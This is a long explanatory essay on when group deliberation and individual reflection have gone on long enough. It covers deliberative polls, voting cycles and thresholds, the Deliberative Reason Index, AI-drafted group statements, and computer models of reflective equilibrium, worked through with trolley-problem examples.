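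Together, the follow-ups are consistent with an effect that wears off over several months, but they differ in topic, country and format as well as in timing. In the Dallas study, the researchers asked about policy only once after the weekend, so they can't tell a steady decline from a quick drop followed by stability. A second follow-up of the same people would help more than another single follow-up elsewhere.

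### How long an event should last

A change of opinion can last for months even if people were still changing their minds on the final day. Boulianne and colleagues describe a one-day poll on energy policy in which support for three of five policies fell by the end of the day and had fallen further at a later follow-up. If the event had lasted longer, its closing questionnaire might have shown lower support.

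Organisers could check whether opinions have settled by asking the main questions partway through, but few do. The Korean reactor poll came closer than most. According to Participedia, participants attended an orientation on 16 September 2017, and the organisers posted them a 70-page sourcebook on 28 September, before the three-day final session. The surveys included one before participants had any information, one after presentations and study materials, and one after the final session (*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 2026). Comparing these separates the effect of studying from that of the session. But without another survey after the last day, nobody can tell whether opinions had settled.

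The 2026 paper gives little reason to trust AI simulations of what participants would do with a few extra days. The researchers built 498 simulated participants from the first survey's records and had them debate the reactors in groups of six. The simulations did not reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or the later changes in them.

#### The last speaker

A fixed ending also gives the final session extra influence, because people answer the questionnaire with it fresh in their minds. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, examined what the 471 Korean participants wanted the government to do after the decision. Local concerns, mainly safety and compensation for people living near reactors, came up 189 times, more than electricity supply. The study materials had barely mentioned compensation, and Kim and Yim trace the answers to a presentation just before the final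 survey, in which a speaker for the anti-reactor side described the hardships of local residents.

They conclude that the last presentation biased the survey. The presentation may have shaped those written answers, but it can't explain the main result, since the speaker's side lost by 40.5% to 59.5%. In a closer vote, the order of speakers could affect the result. Organisers could split the participants into two halves and have a different side speak last to each, or they could leave a night between the last presentation and the questionnaire.

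#### One weekend or several

Most mini-publics are short. Of ten earlier studies that Boulianne and colleagues list, eight covered events lasting a weekend or less, and the other two covered five-day panels of 24 people. The researchers suspect that the length of Edmonton's mini-public, 42 hours, helped produce lasting changes, but its members also wrote recommendations together, and the study can't separate the effects of length and joint writing.

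In an earlier experiment, 79 people discussed energy policy for just two hours. Opinions changed significantly among those who had to write a joint statement but not among those who only voted, which suggests that the task matters. Writing together takes more thought, but it also puts pressure on people to agree, so a larger change in opinion doesn't necessarily mean that people thought more carefully.

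The Good Council in Austria had more time. Between March and June 2024, 50 residents met over six weekends to discuss wealth inequality and decide how to give away 25 million euros from the heiress Marlene Engelhorn. They spent the first two weekends mostly listening to experts, then worked on proposals in groups and allocated the money. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, compared the members with volunteers the selection algorithm had not picked.

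Only 14% of the unselected volunteers could say roughly how much of the country's wealth the richest 1% own, and the share was about 31 percentage points higher among members. The members had also converged on details of tax policy, notably that the first million euros should be tax-free. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring how far people shared their own group's favourite tax options, the volunteers averaged 0.38 and the members scored about 0.41 higher. General support for taxing wealth and inheritance was no higher among members, but it was close to the maximum in both groups.

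The extra weekends seem to have helped people work out a detailed proposal more than they changed anyone's basic position. Some of the convergence may have come from the council's decision rule, under which a serious objection normally halted the process until the members resolved it. It is hard to tell whether the agreement lasted, because the group was small and only 56% of its members, about 28 people, answered a follow-up survey eight months later.

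A single weekend makes it easier to recruit a large sample. A simple random sample of 523 people has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 14 for 50 people, and both figures are larger if members of the same discussion group influence each other. A weekend therefore suits a government that wants to know how an informed public would divide over existing proposals, while several weekends make more sense when participants have to write the proposals themselves.

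Organisers could ask the main questions privately at the end of each day. Edmonton's organisers polled their panel with electronic clickers during meetings, but they immediately showed everyone the results, which invites people to follow the majority. If private answers are still shifting on the last day, organisers may not be able to extend the event, but they can publish the size of that day's change with the final result.

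## Deciding while people still disagree

The South Korean reactor panel chose between two options, so its vote was sure to produce a winner unless it tied. With three or more options, a majority may prefer another option to whichever one the group picks, so a vote may not settle the question. Discussion can prevent this even if it doesn't bring people's first choices closer together.

### Agreeing on what the choice is about

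Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara sit on a hospital panel that must decide whether nurses should always, sometimes or never be involved when a patient uses drugs on the ward.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| **Ben** | Sometimes | Never | Always |
| **Cara** | Never | Always | Sometimes |

Ann and Cara prefer "always" to "sometimes", Ann and Ben prefer "sometimes" to "never", and Ben and Cara prefer "never" to "always", so every option loses to another by two votes to one. If the panel kept replacing the current winner with whatever a majority preferred to it, the voting would cycle without ever settling. If the chair allows only two votes, whichever option is left out of the first vote wins the second.

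The options have a natural order, from no involvement to constant involvement. Ann and Ben each have a favourite and like the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Cara doesn't fit this pattern. She ranks "always" above "sometimes", perhaps because she thinks patients suffer most when they can't tell what will happen. A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in some order where everyone's preferences follow the same pattern as Ann's and Ben's.

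Now suppose the discussion persuades Cara that less involvement is always better, so she ranks "never" first, "sometimes" second and "always" third. "Sometimes" then beats "always" with the votes of Ben and Cara, and beats "never" with those of Ann and Ben. The cycle is gone, although all three still have different first choices. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if any odd number of people with single-peaked preferences line up by their favourite option, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every alternative.

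#### Evidence from deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation moves real groups towards this pattern. They used nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia, whose participants had ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues. In a large group somebody almost always has an unusual ranking, so the researchers measured how close each group came. They looked for the order of options that fitted the most people and calculated

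S = m / n,

where m is the number of people whose rankings fit that order and n is the size of the group. S is 1 if everyone fits, but it can't fall to 0. With three options and no ties, some option is the last choice of at most a third of the group. Putting that option in the middle fits everybody else, so S is at least 2/3. The minimum is 1/3 with four options and 2/15 with five.

| Issues | Average S before | Average S after | Change |
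|---|---|---|---|
| Seven little-discussed issues (Texan electricity policies, tax-sharing near New Haven) | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Three in between (goals for Texan electricity supply) | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| Three well-known issues (the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |

Across all 13 issues, S rose by 0.101 on average. List and colleagues had expected little change on the well-known issues, since people had talked about them before the polls. The rise was also larger among participants who did well on a factual quiz at the end (0.147) than among the rest (0.052). That is some evidence that learning mattered, although those who did well may have differed from the rest in other ways.

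S rose most, from 0.515 to 0.803, on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share the tax revenue from new businesses. The options ranged from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. People's first choices stayed about as divided as before. At the start, 43 people put local control first and 48 chose state incentives. By the end, 51 chose voluntary agreements and 44 chose state incentives. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice went from 32% to 31%. That chance fell on nine of the 13 issues.

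An experiment within the New Haven poll helps to show that the discussions caused the change. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that half the small groups discussed tax-sharing first and then the airport, while the other half discussed them in the reverse order. Participants filled in a questionnaire between the two discussions. List and colleagues report that, on tax-sharing, most or all of each half's rise in S came in the period when it discussed that issue.

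On all 13 issues in these polls, though, one option already beat or tied with every other before anyone had deliberated, so the polls don't show that deliberation can get a group out of a cycle. After deliberation, a different option was in that position on eight of the issues.

An organiser who wants to know whether a group can settle a question by majority should therefore ask for full rankings and compare every pair of options. A high S is still useful because it makes a cycle less likely if some people later change their rankings. It also lets the organiser present the winner as a middle position, provided people had the same scale in mind and didn't just copy the ranking of a party or politician they trust.

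Putting everything on one scale can also leave out good arguments. Cara objected to "sometimes" because patients wouldn't know what to expect, which has little to do with how much nurses should be involved. If she was right, the panel got rid of its cycle by dropping a good objection.

### Agreeing on which reasons support which option

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people can keep their different values, beliefs and preferences and still reach what they call meta-consensus. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, sets out its three kinds: agreement on which values are legitimate, which beliefs and reasons are credible, or which options are acceptable. A clinician and a patient might agree on all of this and still vote differently because they give different weight to a nurse's safety and a patient's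 freedom.

*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) added a second goal, a consistent link between people's reasons and their preferences. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measures this link with the Deliberative Reason Index, which is based on the idea that two people should agree on how to rank the options about as much as they agree on the considerations.

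#### How the index works

Participants answer a two-part survey before and after deliberating. First they place about 20 to 40 statements about the issue on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree". Then they rank policy options, usually fewer than ten.

For every pair of participants, the researchers work out how strongly their answers to the statements correlate, and separately how strongly their rankings of the options correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means that they put it in the opposite order. The gap between a pair's two correlations shows how inconsistent the pair is. In the formula that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives,

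index = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs).

Here is an invented example with three people.

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann and Ben** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Ann and Cara** | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Ben and Cara** | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the index is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Ann and Cara disagree about almost everything but are fairly consistent, because their different views of the issue go with different choices. Ben and Cara see the issue in nearly opposite ways, but their rankings of the options are only slightly opposed. This mismatch lowers the index and suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected reasons with choices the way the rest of the group has.

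#### What the cases showed

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums in Western countries. It rose in 16 of them, and taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. In the most dramatic case, 12 citizens in Queensland discussed a rough track through the Daintree rainforest, with options ranging from sealing it with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land. They had agreed fairly well on the considerations beforehand, but their preferences didn't reflect this, which the researchers blame on misleading claims from both the environmental and development camps. The index rose from −0.07 to 0.49, which means the average gap between a pair's two correlations fell from 0.54 to 0.26.

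The Queensland jurors also came to agree more on what to do, so their case doesn't show what happens to the index when a group stays split. The pairs in other forums who kept disagreeing about both considerations and options, but whose two correlations moved closer together, are more relevant. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the index improved in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice.

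#### Objections to the index

One worry is that people may simply conform. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that people who adopt the majority's preferences without changing their view of the considerations would lower the index. But they concede that conformity on both preferences and considerations would raise it. If everyone in a group gave identical answers, the group would score a perfect 1, whether its members had thought hard or copied each other.

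People would also get the same score on the index whether they fitted their preferences to their reasons or made up reasons for what they already wanted.

The scores also depend on which statements the survey includes. If it leaves out a consideration that influences a minority, their preferences will look inconsistent when they aren't. Researchers traditionally collect statements from long interviews and media coverage, but Flechtner notes that they have no standard procedure, which makes scores from different surveys hard to compare. The analysis of the 19 forums also covered only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, and those who skipped a survey may have been less engaged.

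Given those limits, the index is more useful for identifying what kind of split a group has than for deciding when to stop. If it is high and has stopped rising, people probably disagree for reasons the group has already heard, and another session of the same kind is unlikely to help. If it is low, a facilitator could look for pairs like Ben and Cara and ask them to explain their rankings to each other.

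### Closing the question with a vote

Even a group that fully understands its disagreement still has to choose, and the prospect of a vote can affect the discussion beforehand. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations* covers the same 19 forums and three later Swiss ones. The index tended not to improve in short events that ended in a vote, had little influence on policy and did little to build the group beforehand. The article suggests that people who expect to vote soon fall back on the preferences they came with. That is plausible, but none of the 22 forums combined voting with thorough group-building, so the vote may not have been the cause.

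#### How large a majority

Some Polish citizens' assemblies adopt a recommendation only if at least 80% of members support it. In Gdańsk, the mayor promised to carry out any proposal that reached this level. Such broad support makes it hard for a city council to dismiss a proposal as the work of one faction. But in an assembly of 60, the threshold also lets 13 people block a proposal that 47 want, which leaves the existing policy in place even if almost nobody likes it.

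A high threshold also limits cycles. A cycle among k options needs k majorities, one for each step. Each person can belong to at most k − 1 of them, because one person's ranking can't be circular. The majorities therefore average at most (k − 1)/k of the group, which is 75% for four options, so an 80% rule can't produce a cycle among four options or fewer. But a high threshold may leave no winner. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, each majority was two-thirds of the panel, so under an 80% rule no option would have beaten any other.

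Juries provide the best evidence of how the required majority affects the length of a deliberation. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12 people. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for about 140 minutes on average, those that needed ten votes for about 100, and those that needed eight for about 75. A higher threshold also gives the majority a reason to listen to the last few dissenters. Members of small minorities took less part when the majority could reach a verdict without them.

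Requiring unanimity leaves a few more cases undecided. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel found that 5.6% of juries failed to reach a verdict where the law required unanimity, compared with 3.1% where it allowed a majority verdict. Other differences between those places may explain part of the gap. Kalven and Zeisel also found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won in about nine cases out of ten. Some of the minority may have given in without being persuaded, so a unanimous verdict is weak evidence that every juror was convinced.

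England and Wales combine the two rules. The judge first asks a jury of 12 for a unanimous verdict, and can accept one supported by ten jurors only after at least two hours of deliberation. An assembly could copy this by requiring 80% at first and accepting a lower figure on the last day. But if it announced the lower figure in advance, a majority that already met it might just wait.

An overall threshold can also hide a split between groups. The nursing item passed even though only half of the panellists who had lived with addiction voted for "always". A rule that also required a majority within each group would have rejected it. Such a rule seems worth considering when the result affects one group more than the other, though it gives a small group a veto.

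#### A vote as a pause

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers a way to accept a majority decision without supposing that the majority must be right. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he treats the vote as a pause in a continuing discussion. The group has to act, so it acts on the view with the most support so far. The minority accepts this for now but keeps the right to reopen the question and try to win people over.

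On this account, a group can legitimately stop deliberating and vote even if opinions would have kept changing. But the losers need a real chance of winning later, so the argument is weaker for decisions that nobody can reverse and for permanent minorities. If clinicians always outnumber patients on a hospital's panels and vote together, better arguments are unlikely to help the patients win later.

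### Group statements written by AI

A group can look for a statement that most of its members would endorse instead of choosing between existing options. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Google DeepMind researchers of an AI mediator for this purpose, called the Habermas Machine. Members of small British groups privately wrote their opinions on topics such as immigration and the minimum wage. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system sent back the draft with the best combined ranking, the members criticised it in writing, and the system revised it.

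The process ended after this single round of criticism, whether or not another would have changed the result. The researchers measured agreement by asking people to judge the statements and by comparing how far apart the members' positions on the question were before and after. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

Flechtner objects that a statement can be popular because its wording suits everyone, even if nobody has taken in anyone else's reasons. The participants read and criticised summaries but didn't talk to each other. However, they became less divided on the question itself, which is some evidence against the objection. Still, people can move closer on a general question and then split over what to do about it. An organiser could check for this by asking people, after they endorse a statement, to rank a few concrete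 policies it might justify. If they rank the policies in opposite ways, the group has agreed on a text but still has to decide what to do.

Flechtner also tested groups made up entirely of leading AI models from late 2025. In 1,320 runs, five AI participants discussed one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies for two rounds. In another 660, they answered the survey twice without discussing the topic. The AI discussions scored about as high as human ones on an automated measure of justification and respect (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4). But with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised the Deliberative Reason Index by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The index rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on Swiss health reform and on begging in Uppsala.

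At the start, the AI participants' answers were only about a third as far apart as people's, so they had little disagreement to work through. In a smaller test of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models viewpoints based on real participants' answers. The models then started further apart than the human groups had, but the index still didn't rise. They came to agree more about the considerations, but their rankings of the policies got no closer. People discussing the same topics had moved closer on both, and more so on the policies.

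## Telling whether judgments and principles are in equilibrium

A person reflecting alone has to decide when their judgments and principles fit together well enough to act on, since they can't settle the question by a vote as a group can. The philosophers who developed the method of reflective equilibrium gave little guidance on how to decide this.

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, before it had a name, while asking what justifies the rules of logic. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) starts from his account. In that account, people change a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but held that agreement between rules and conclusions is all the justification either needs. In describing the method, he didn't say how to choose between changing the rule and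 giving up the conclusion, or how long to keep adjusting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that John Rawls, who named the method, wanted people to start only from considered judgments. These are judgments people make with confidence, adequate information and nothing to gain. Some convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, are firm enough to test principles against. But Rawls called even these "provisional fixed points", because later reflection could overturn them.

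Norman Daniels required that, in the wide version of the method, background theories, such as theories of what a person is, rest on different judgments from the principles they support. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. They then defend the principle with the theory that nobody is responsible for their own choices, but they hold this theory only because of the original conviction. The conviction, principle and theory all fit together, but the theory adds no support. Daniels's requirement rules out such cases, but neither he nor Rawls gave a test for when the process is finished.

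### A model with a stopping rule

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a computer model, partly to answer critics who doubt that its metaphors describe a definite procedure.

The model has a fixed list of sentences on a topic, including their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They reject a sentence by accepting its negation, and they may have no view on some sentences. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments may still conflict indirectly. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as principles.

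The model scores every combination of commitments and theory on three measures. If the list has n sentences, not counting negations, then

account = 1 − (mismatches / n)²

systematicity = 1 − ((principles − 1) / consequences)²

faithfulness = 1 − (losses / n)².

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply adds 1 to the mismatches, and each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view adds 0.3. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences, and the principles themselves count as consequences. Faithfulness measures how far the person has kept their initial commitments. Each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed adds 1 to the losses, while new commitments add nothing.

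The overall score, which Beisbart and his co-authors call the achievement function, is a weighted average:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness,

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The person then alternates between two kinds of revision.

1. They keep their commitments and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
2. They keep that theory and choose the commitments that give the highest score.
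3. They repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

If what they already have ties for the highest score, they keep it. If several new options tie, the model picks one at random.

### Four sentences about trolleys

A small example uses four sentences from the philosophical debate about killing one person to save five.

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
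2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workers.
4. A person must let five others die if saving them requires killing someone.

Suppose someone starts by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no view on sentence 4. Sentence 4 implies that sentences 1 and 3 are true and sentence 2 is false. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

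If they adopt sentence 4 as their only principle, it contradicts one of their commitments, and they have no view on one of its consequences, sentence 4 itself. The mismatches total 1.3, so account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The other two measures are 1, and the score is 0.942. No other theory scores higher, so they adopt sentence 4. Adopting their three judgments as three separate principles, for example, would raise account to 0.994 but lower systematicity to 0.75 and the score to 0.909.

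They then revise their commitments by accepting sentence 4 and reversing their view of sentence 2. This makes the match perfect but slightly reduces faithfulness, and the score rises to 0.994. Another pass changes nothing. The person now believes that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

Many people would sooner give up the principle than that judgment, and the model produces that result with different weights. Suppose account has a weight of 0.80 and the other two measures 0.10 each. The three separate principles then score higher in the first round, 0.971 to 0.916. They also imply that sentence 4 is false, so the person rejects it, which raises their score to 0.975. Another pass again changes nothing.

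This second person has stopped too early by their own standards. They would score 0.994 if they adopted sentence 4 as their theory and all its consequences as their commitments. But the procedure changes only one of the two at a time, and switching to sentence 4 while keeping their present commitments would lower the score to 0.80.

### Three kinds of end point

The process always reaches a fixed point, where no available revision is an improvement. This is because there are only finitely many combinations of commitments and theory, and the person can never return to an earlier one, since every revision that changes anything raises the score.

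This proof holds only while the sentences, arguments, initial commitments and weights stay the same. A new thought experiment adds a sentence to the list and may start the process again. Someone who kept adjusting the weights could keep returning to the same positions. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or each individual should determine the weights. Individuals who set their own would do better to choose them early, because choosing them after seeing where reflection leads could let them justify stopping at almost any position.

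A global optimum is a combination that no other combination beats. A fixed point need not be a global optimum, as the second person in the trolley example shows. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the commitments are exactly the consequences of the theory. Some global optima are not full equilibria, for example because the person gives faithfulness so much weight that they keep a conviction their principles can't explain.

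#### A perfect fit that doesn't last

Case C, an example in the 2021 paper by Beisbart and colleagues, shows why it can be premature to stop once principles and judgments match.

The list has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The person starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The scores below follow from the model's formulas.

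| Step | Principles | Accepted | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Choose a theory** | 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | None | 0.970 |
| **2. Revise commitments** | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.987 |
| **3. Choose a theory** | 2 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.991 |
| **4. Revise commitments** | 2 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.992 |
| **5 and 6. Repeat both** | 2 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.992 |

After step 2, the commitments are exactly what the theory implies, but sentence 3 is a principle that explains only itself. In step 3, the person drops it from the theory, which reduces account slightly and increases systematicity by more. No principle then supports the commitment to sentence 3, so in step 4 the person drops that commitment too.

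The last revision raised the score by only 0.001, but it removed one of the person's original convictions. A small improvement in overall fit is therefore poor evidence that someone's views have settled. Only a complete pass that changes neither the theory nor the commitments shows that they have reached a fixed point.

Case C also has two equally good end points. In step 1, sentences 1 and 7 would have made as good a theory as 2 and 3, and the choice between the pairs was random. Choosing 1 and 7 can lead to a full equilibrium built on sentence 1, which contradicts sentence 2. One person with one starting point and one set of weights could end up with either of two incompatible theories.

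### How good the end points are

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with the seven sentences of case C and random initial commitments. In 95% of them, the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. They ran another 500 with the starting points of their four worked examples and random weights. In these, 88% of the fixed points were global optima, and 65% of those were full equilibria.

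These figures come from one simple network of arguments, in which two rival principles each account neatly for about half of the topic. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on 200 random networks of six to nine sentences, using 36 combinations of weights. They also tested a variant in which the person can change their view of only one sentence at each step. This is closer to how people reflect, since nobody can compare every possible theory at once.

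| Simulations | Fixed points that were global optima | Fixed points that were full equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **One network, random starting points (2021)** | 95% | 71% |
| **One network, random weights (2021)** | 88% | 57% |
| **Random networks, original rules (2024)** | 76% | 9% |
| **Random networks, one sentence at a time (2024)** | 33% | 5% |

The 2024 averages include weightings that few people would choose, such as a weight of only 0.1 for account. But even with weights close to those of case C, only about 57% to 66% of the fixed points in the random networks were global optima. The 95% in the first study is therefore probably due largely to its tidy network.

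On these figures, someone who revises one belief at a time until they find nothing more to change has about a one in three chance of having reached the best combination by their own standards. They can improve their chances by occasionally trying a rival principle together with all the judgments that would go with it. In the trolley example, this would have taken the second person from 0.975 to 0.994.

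Freivogel and Cacean found that the original model also finishes quickly, often revising the commitments only once, so case C is longer than usual. The one-sentence variant needed many more steps, and the number seemed to grow with the length of the list. So when a person's reflection ends quickly, they may have found a good fit at once, or they may have considered only small changes.

### Different starting points, different equilibria

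In 1974, Peter Singer objected that people's initial differences could survive Rawls's method. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed the objection in 2010, describing a line of thought on which a good method should, over time, bring rational people who follow it perfectly to the same view. They also point out that someone could start from the judgment that killing at random is morally required. If that person holds it firmly enough, adjusting their judgments and principles to fit each other may leave it in place.

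Freivogel used the 2021 model to test how far the method helps people converge. The simulations covered 13,000 random networks of seven sentences, each with two random starting points. The weights were the same as for the first person in the trolley example, and they favoured reaching full equilibria.

Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. For 10,440 of these (77%), it was the only one. The rest could lead to several, depending on how the model broke ties. In 2,444 networks, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but only 648 of these pairs (27%) reached the same one. So in the model, two people who start from different points in the same network usually reach different equilibria, even when each can reach only one.

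Two people's views can differ and still be compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, the share with compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise came from people removing their own contradictions, not from moving closer to each other. Many of the random starting points contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with any other set of commitments. The number of sentences on which two people gave the same answer rose only slightly.

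Of the pairs that were compatible at the start, 17% ended up incompatible. This happened when the only theories that covered both people's commitments were so complicated that each person chose a simpler one, and the two simpler theories conflicted.

A further set of simulations used every possible starting point in 30 networks. One network had 2,186 possible starting points, of which 1,143 reached a full equilibrium. Those 1,143 led to just 22 different sets of commitments. The other networks gave similar results, with a median of 22. This answers the objection that the method lets people justify any set of views they like.

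In all 30 networks, every sentence was accepted in at least one full equilibrium and rejected in another. Looking for equilibrium can therefore help a person rule out most combinations of views, but reaching one doesn't show that any particular judgment in it would have survived a different starting point.

The simulated people also had more in common than real people would, because both members of each pair used the same arguments and gave the same weights to account, systematicity and faithfulness. Raising the weight on systematicity made compatible outcomes more common, probably because it leaves fewer theories worth choosing. So some of the convergence comes from a shared preference for simple theories, and people who disagree about how much simplicity matters would probably converge less.

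#### When cases arrive one at a time

In the 2021 model, the person can see the whole topic from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled people who encounter cases one by one, as philosophers do when someone comes up with a new thought experiment.

Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. A person has intuitions about whether the principle should cover some of these cases. If an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can choose a new central case, change the limit, override the intuition, or put the case aside for later.

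In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, ten simulated people each worked through the cases without talking to the others. All of them reached an equilibrium, which the model guarantees by design. But when they began with different principles, they ended with close to ten different equilibria. They came closest to agreeing when they all began with the same principle, took the cases in the same order, ranked the features in the same way and had the same habits for resolving conflicts, though even then they didn't always agree.

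In this model, people diverged more when they had more intuitions. Each conflict between an intuition and a principle is a point at which two careful people can choose differently, and each choice affects later ones. Kelly and McGrath had suggested that people might converge if they all began with justified judgments. But in the model, people who had the same principle and intuitions and considered cases in the same order could still diverge.

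The model may exaggerate the problem because its people never reopen a case once they have classified it, so an early choice limits all later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this simplification to help each person reach an equilibrium, but it also removes a way for two people to undo an early difference. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who shared information would converge more quickly and reliably.

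#### The pluralist reply

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept that it has several possible end points. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that we can accept that someone has searched carefully for equilibrium without thinking their principles are justified. When two people arrive at different principles, he would have them find out where their reasoning diverged. They may have started with different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. At each of these points, they can ask whose decision was better and whether they should change their own.

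If they find no fault in how either view was reached, Scanlon concludes that both views are equally justified. He regards this as pluralism rather than relativism, because the claim that two views are equally good is as objective as the claim that one is better.

This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way of justifying beliefs, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether they would have reached the same view from a different starting point. Scanlon's questions could show that two people differ because of a mistake, or equally because of the order in which they thought about things.

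For political questions, partial agreement may be enough. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different religions and moral outlooks could reach the same political principles through their own reflection and for their own reasons. Two people could, for example, agree on a law about assisted dying while disagreeing about why life matters. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, proposes using the 2021 model to study when such agreement is possible.

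#### What seven sentences can show

Real topics are much larger than these examples. Freivogel and Cacean note in the report's closing chapter, *Summary*, that reconstructing one well-known article on the trolley problem takes 25 sentences. With that many, a person following the original rules would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each revision. The results for short lists give no solid basis for predicting results for longer ones. One discouraging sign is that, in the one-sentence variant, the share of fixed points that were global optima fell as the lists grew from six sentences to nine.

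The model also leaves out things that matter to people who reflect. It gives every commitment the same weight, so a firm conviction is as easy to give up as a passing opinion. It connects sentences only through deductive arguments, although background theories can enter through those arguments. A theory with a single principle counts as perfectly systematic even if nothing else follows from it. Beisbart and colleagues suggest ways to fill some of these gaps, such as giving commitments different weights.

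The simulations are more useful as counterexamples than as forecasts. Case C shows that an exact fit can come before the end of the process, and the trolley example shows that the process can end below the best score. Both could also happen in a longer reflection. The percentages are little help in estimating how often a real person would stop too early or disagree with someone else.

### What a person can check

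Someone reflecting on a limited topic can still test whether they have reached an equilibrium. They need a written list of their judgments and principles, because they can easily change a view without noticing.

#### A full pass without revision

The person goes through every principle and asks whether a simpler or better one would cover the same judgments. Then they go through every judgment and ask whether they would still make it, given the principles. If they change anything, they start again. In case C, this check would have caught the unnecessary principle that remained after step 2.

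A clean pass is more convincing if the person goes through the list in a new order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If a new order changes the result, the person either hasn't reached a fixed point or could reach more than one.

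Anyone checking for equilibrium should also consider at least one rival theory together with the judgments it would require. Someone who rejects diverting the trolley could ask how their views would look if they accepted diverting it and gave up the ban on killing one person to save five. They can then compare the two complete positions, instead of asking whether the rival principle fits their current judgments.

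#### New cases

A check that finds no conflicts covers only the judgments already on the list. The person can also test their principles on cases they haven't considered, preferably chosen by someone who disagrees with them. They should write down their judgment about each case before working out what the principles imply, because otherwise the principles may shape the judgment that is supposed to test them.

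A run of new cases without a revision is some evidence that the equilibrium will last, but the run has to be fairly long. If each new case had a 14% chance of forcing a revision, 20 cases in a row would still pass without a revision about one time in 20. The test cases also have to be typical of those to come, so a principle's success on twenty variations of the trolley problem is weak evidence that it will handle a shortage of hospital beds.

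If a case does force a revision, the size of the revision determines how much the person needs to recheck. Adding an exception for one unusual situation may leave the rest of their views intact, but giving up a principle that supports many other judgments requires going through the whole list again.

#### Other people's equilibria

The person can also compare their result with those of others who have thought about the topic as carefully, especially people who started from different judgments. If several of them reached the same view by different routes, the view probably depends less on where any of them began. Agreement among people who share teachers and a reading list is much weaker evidence of this.

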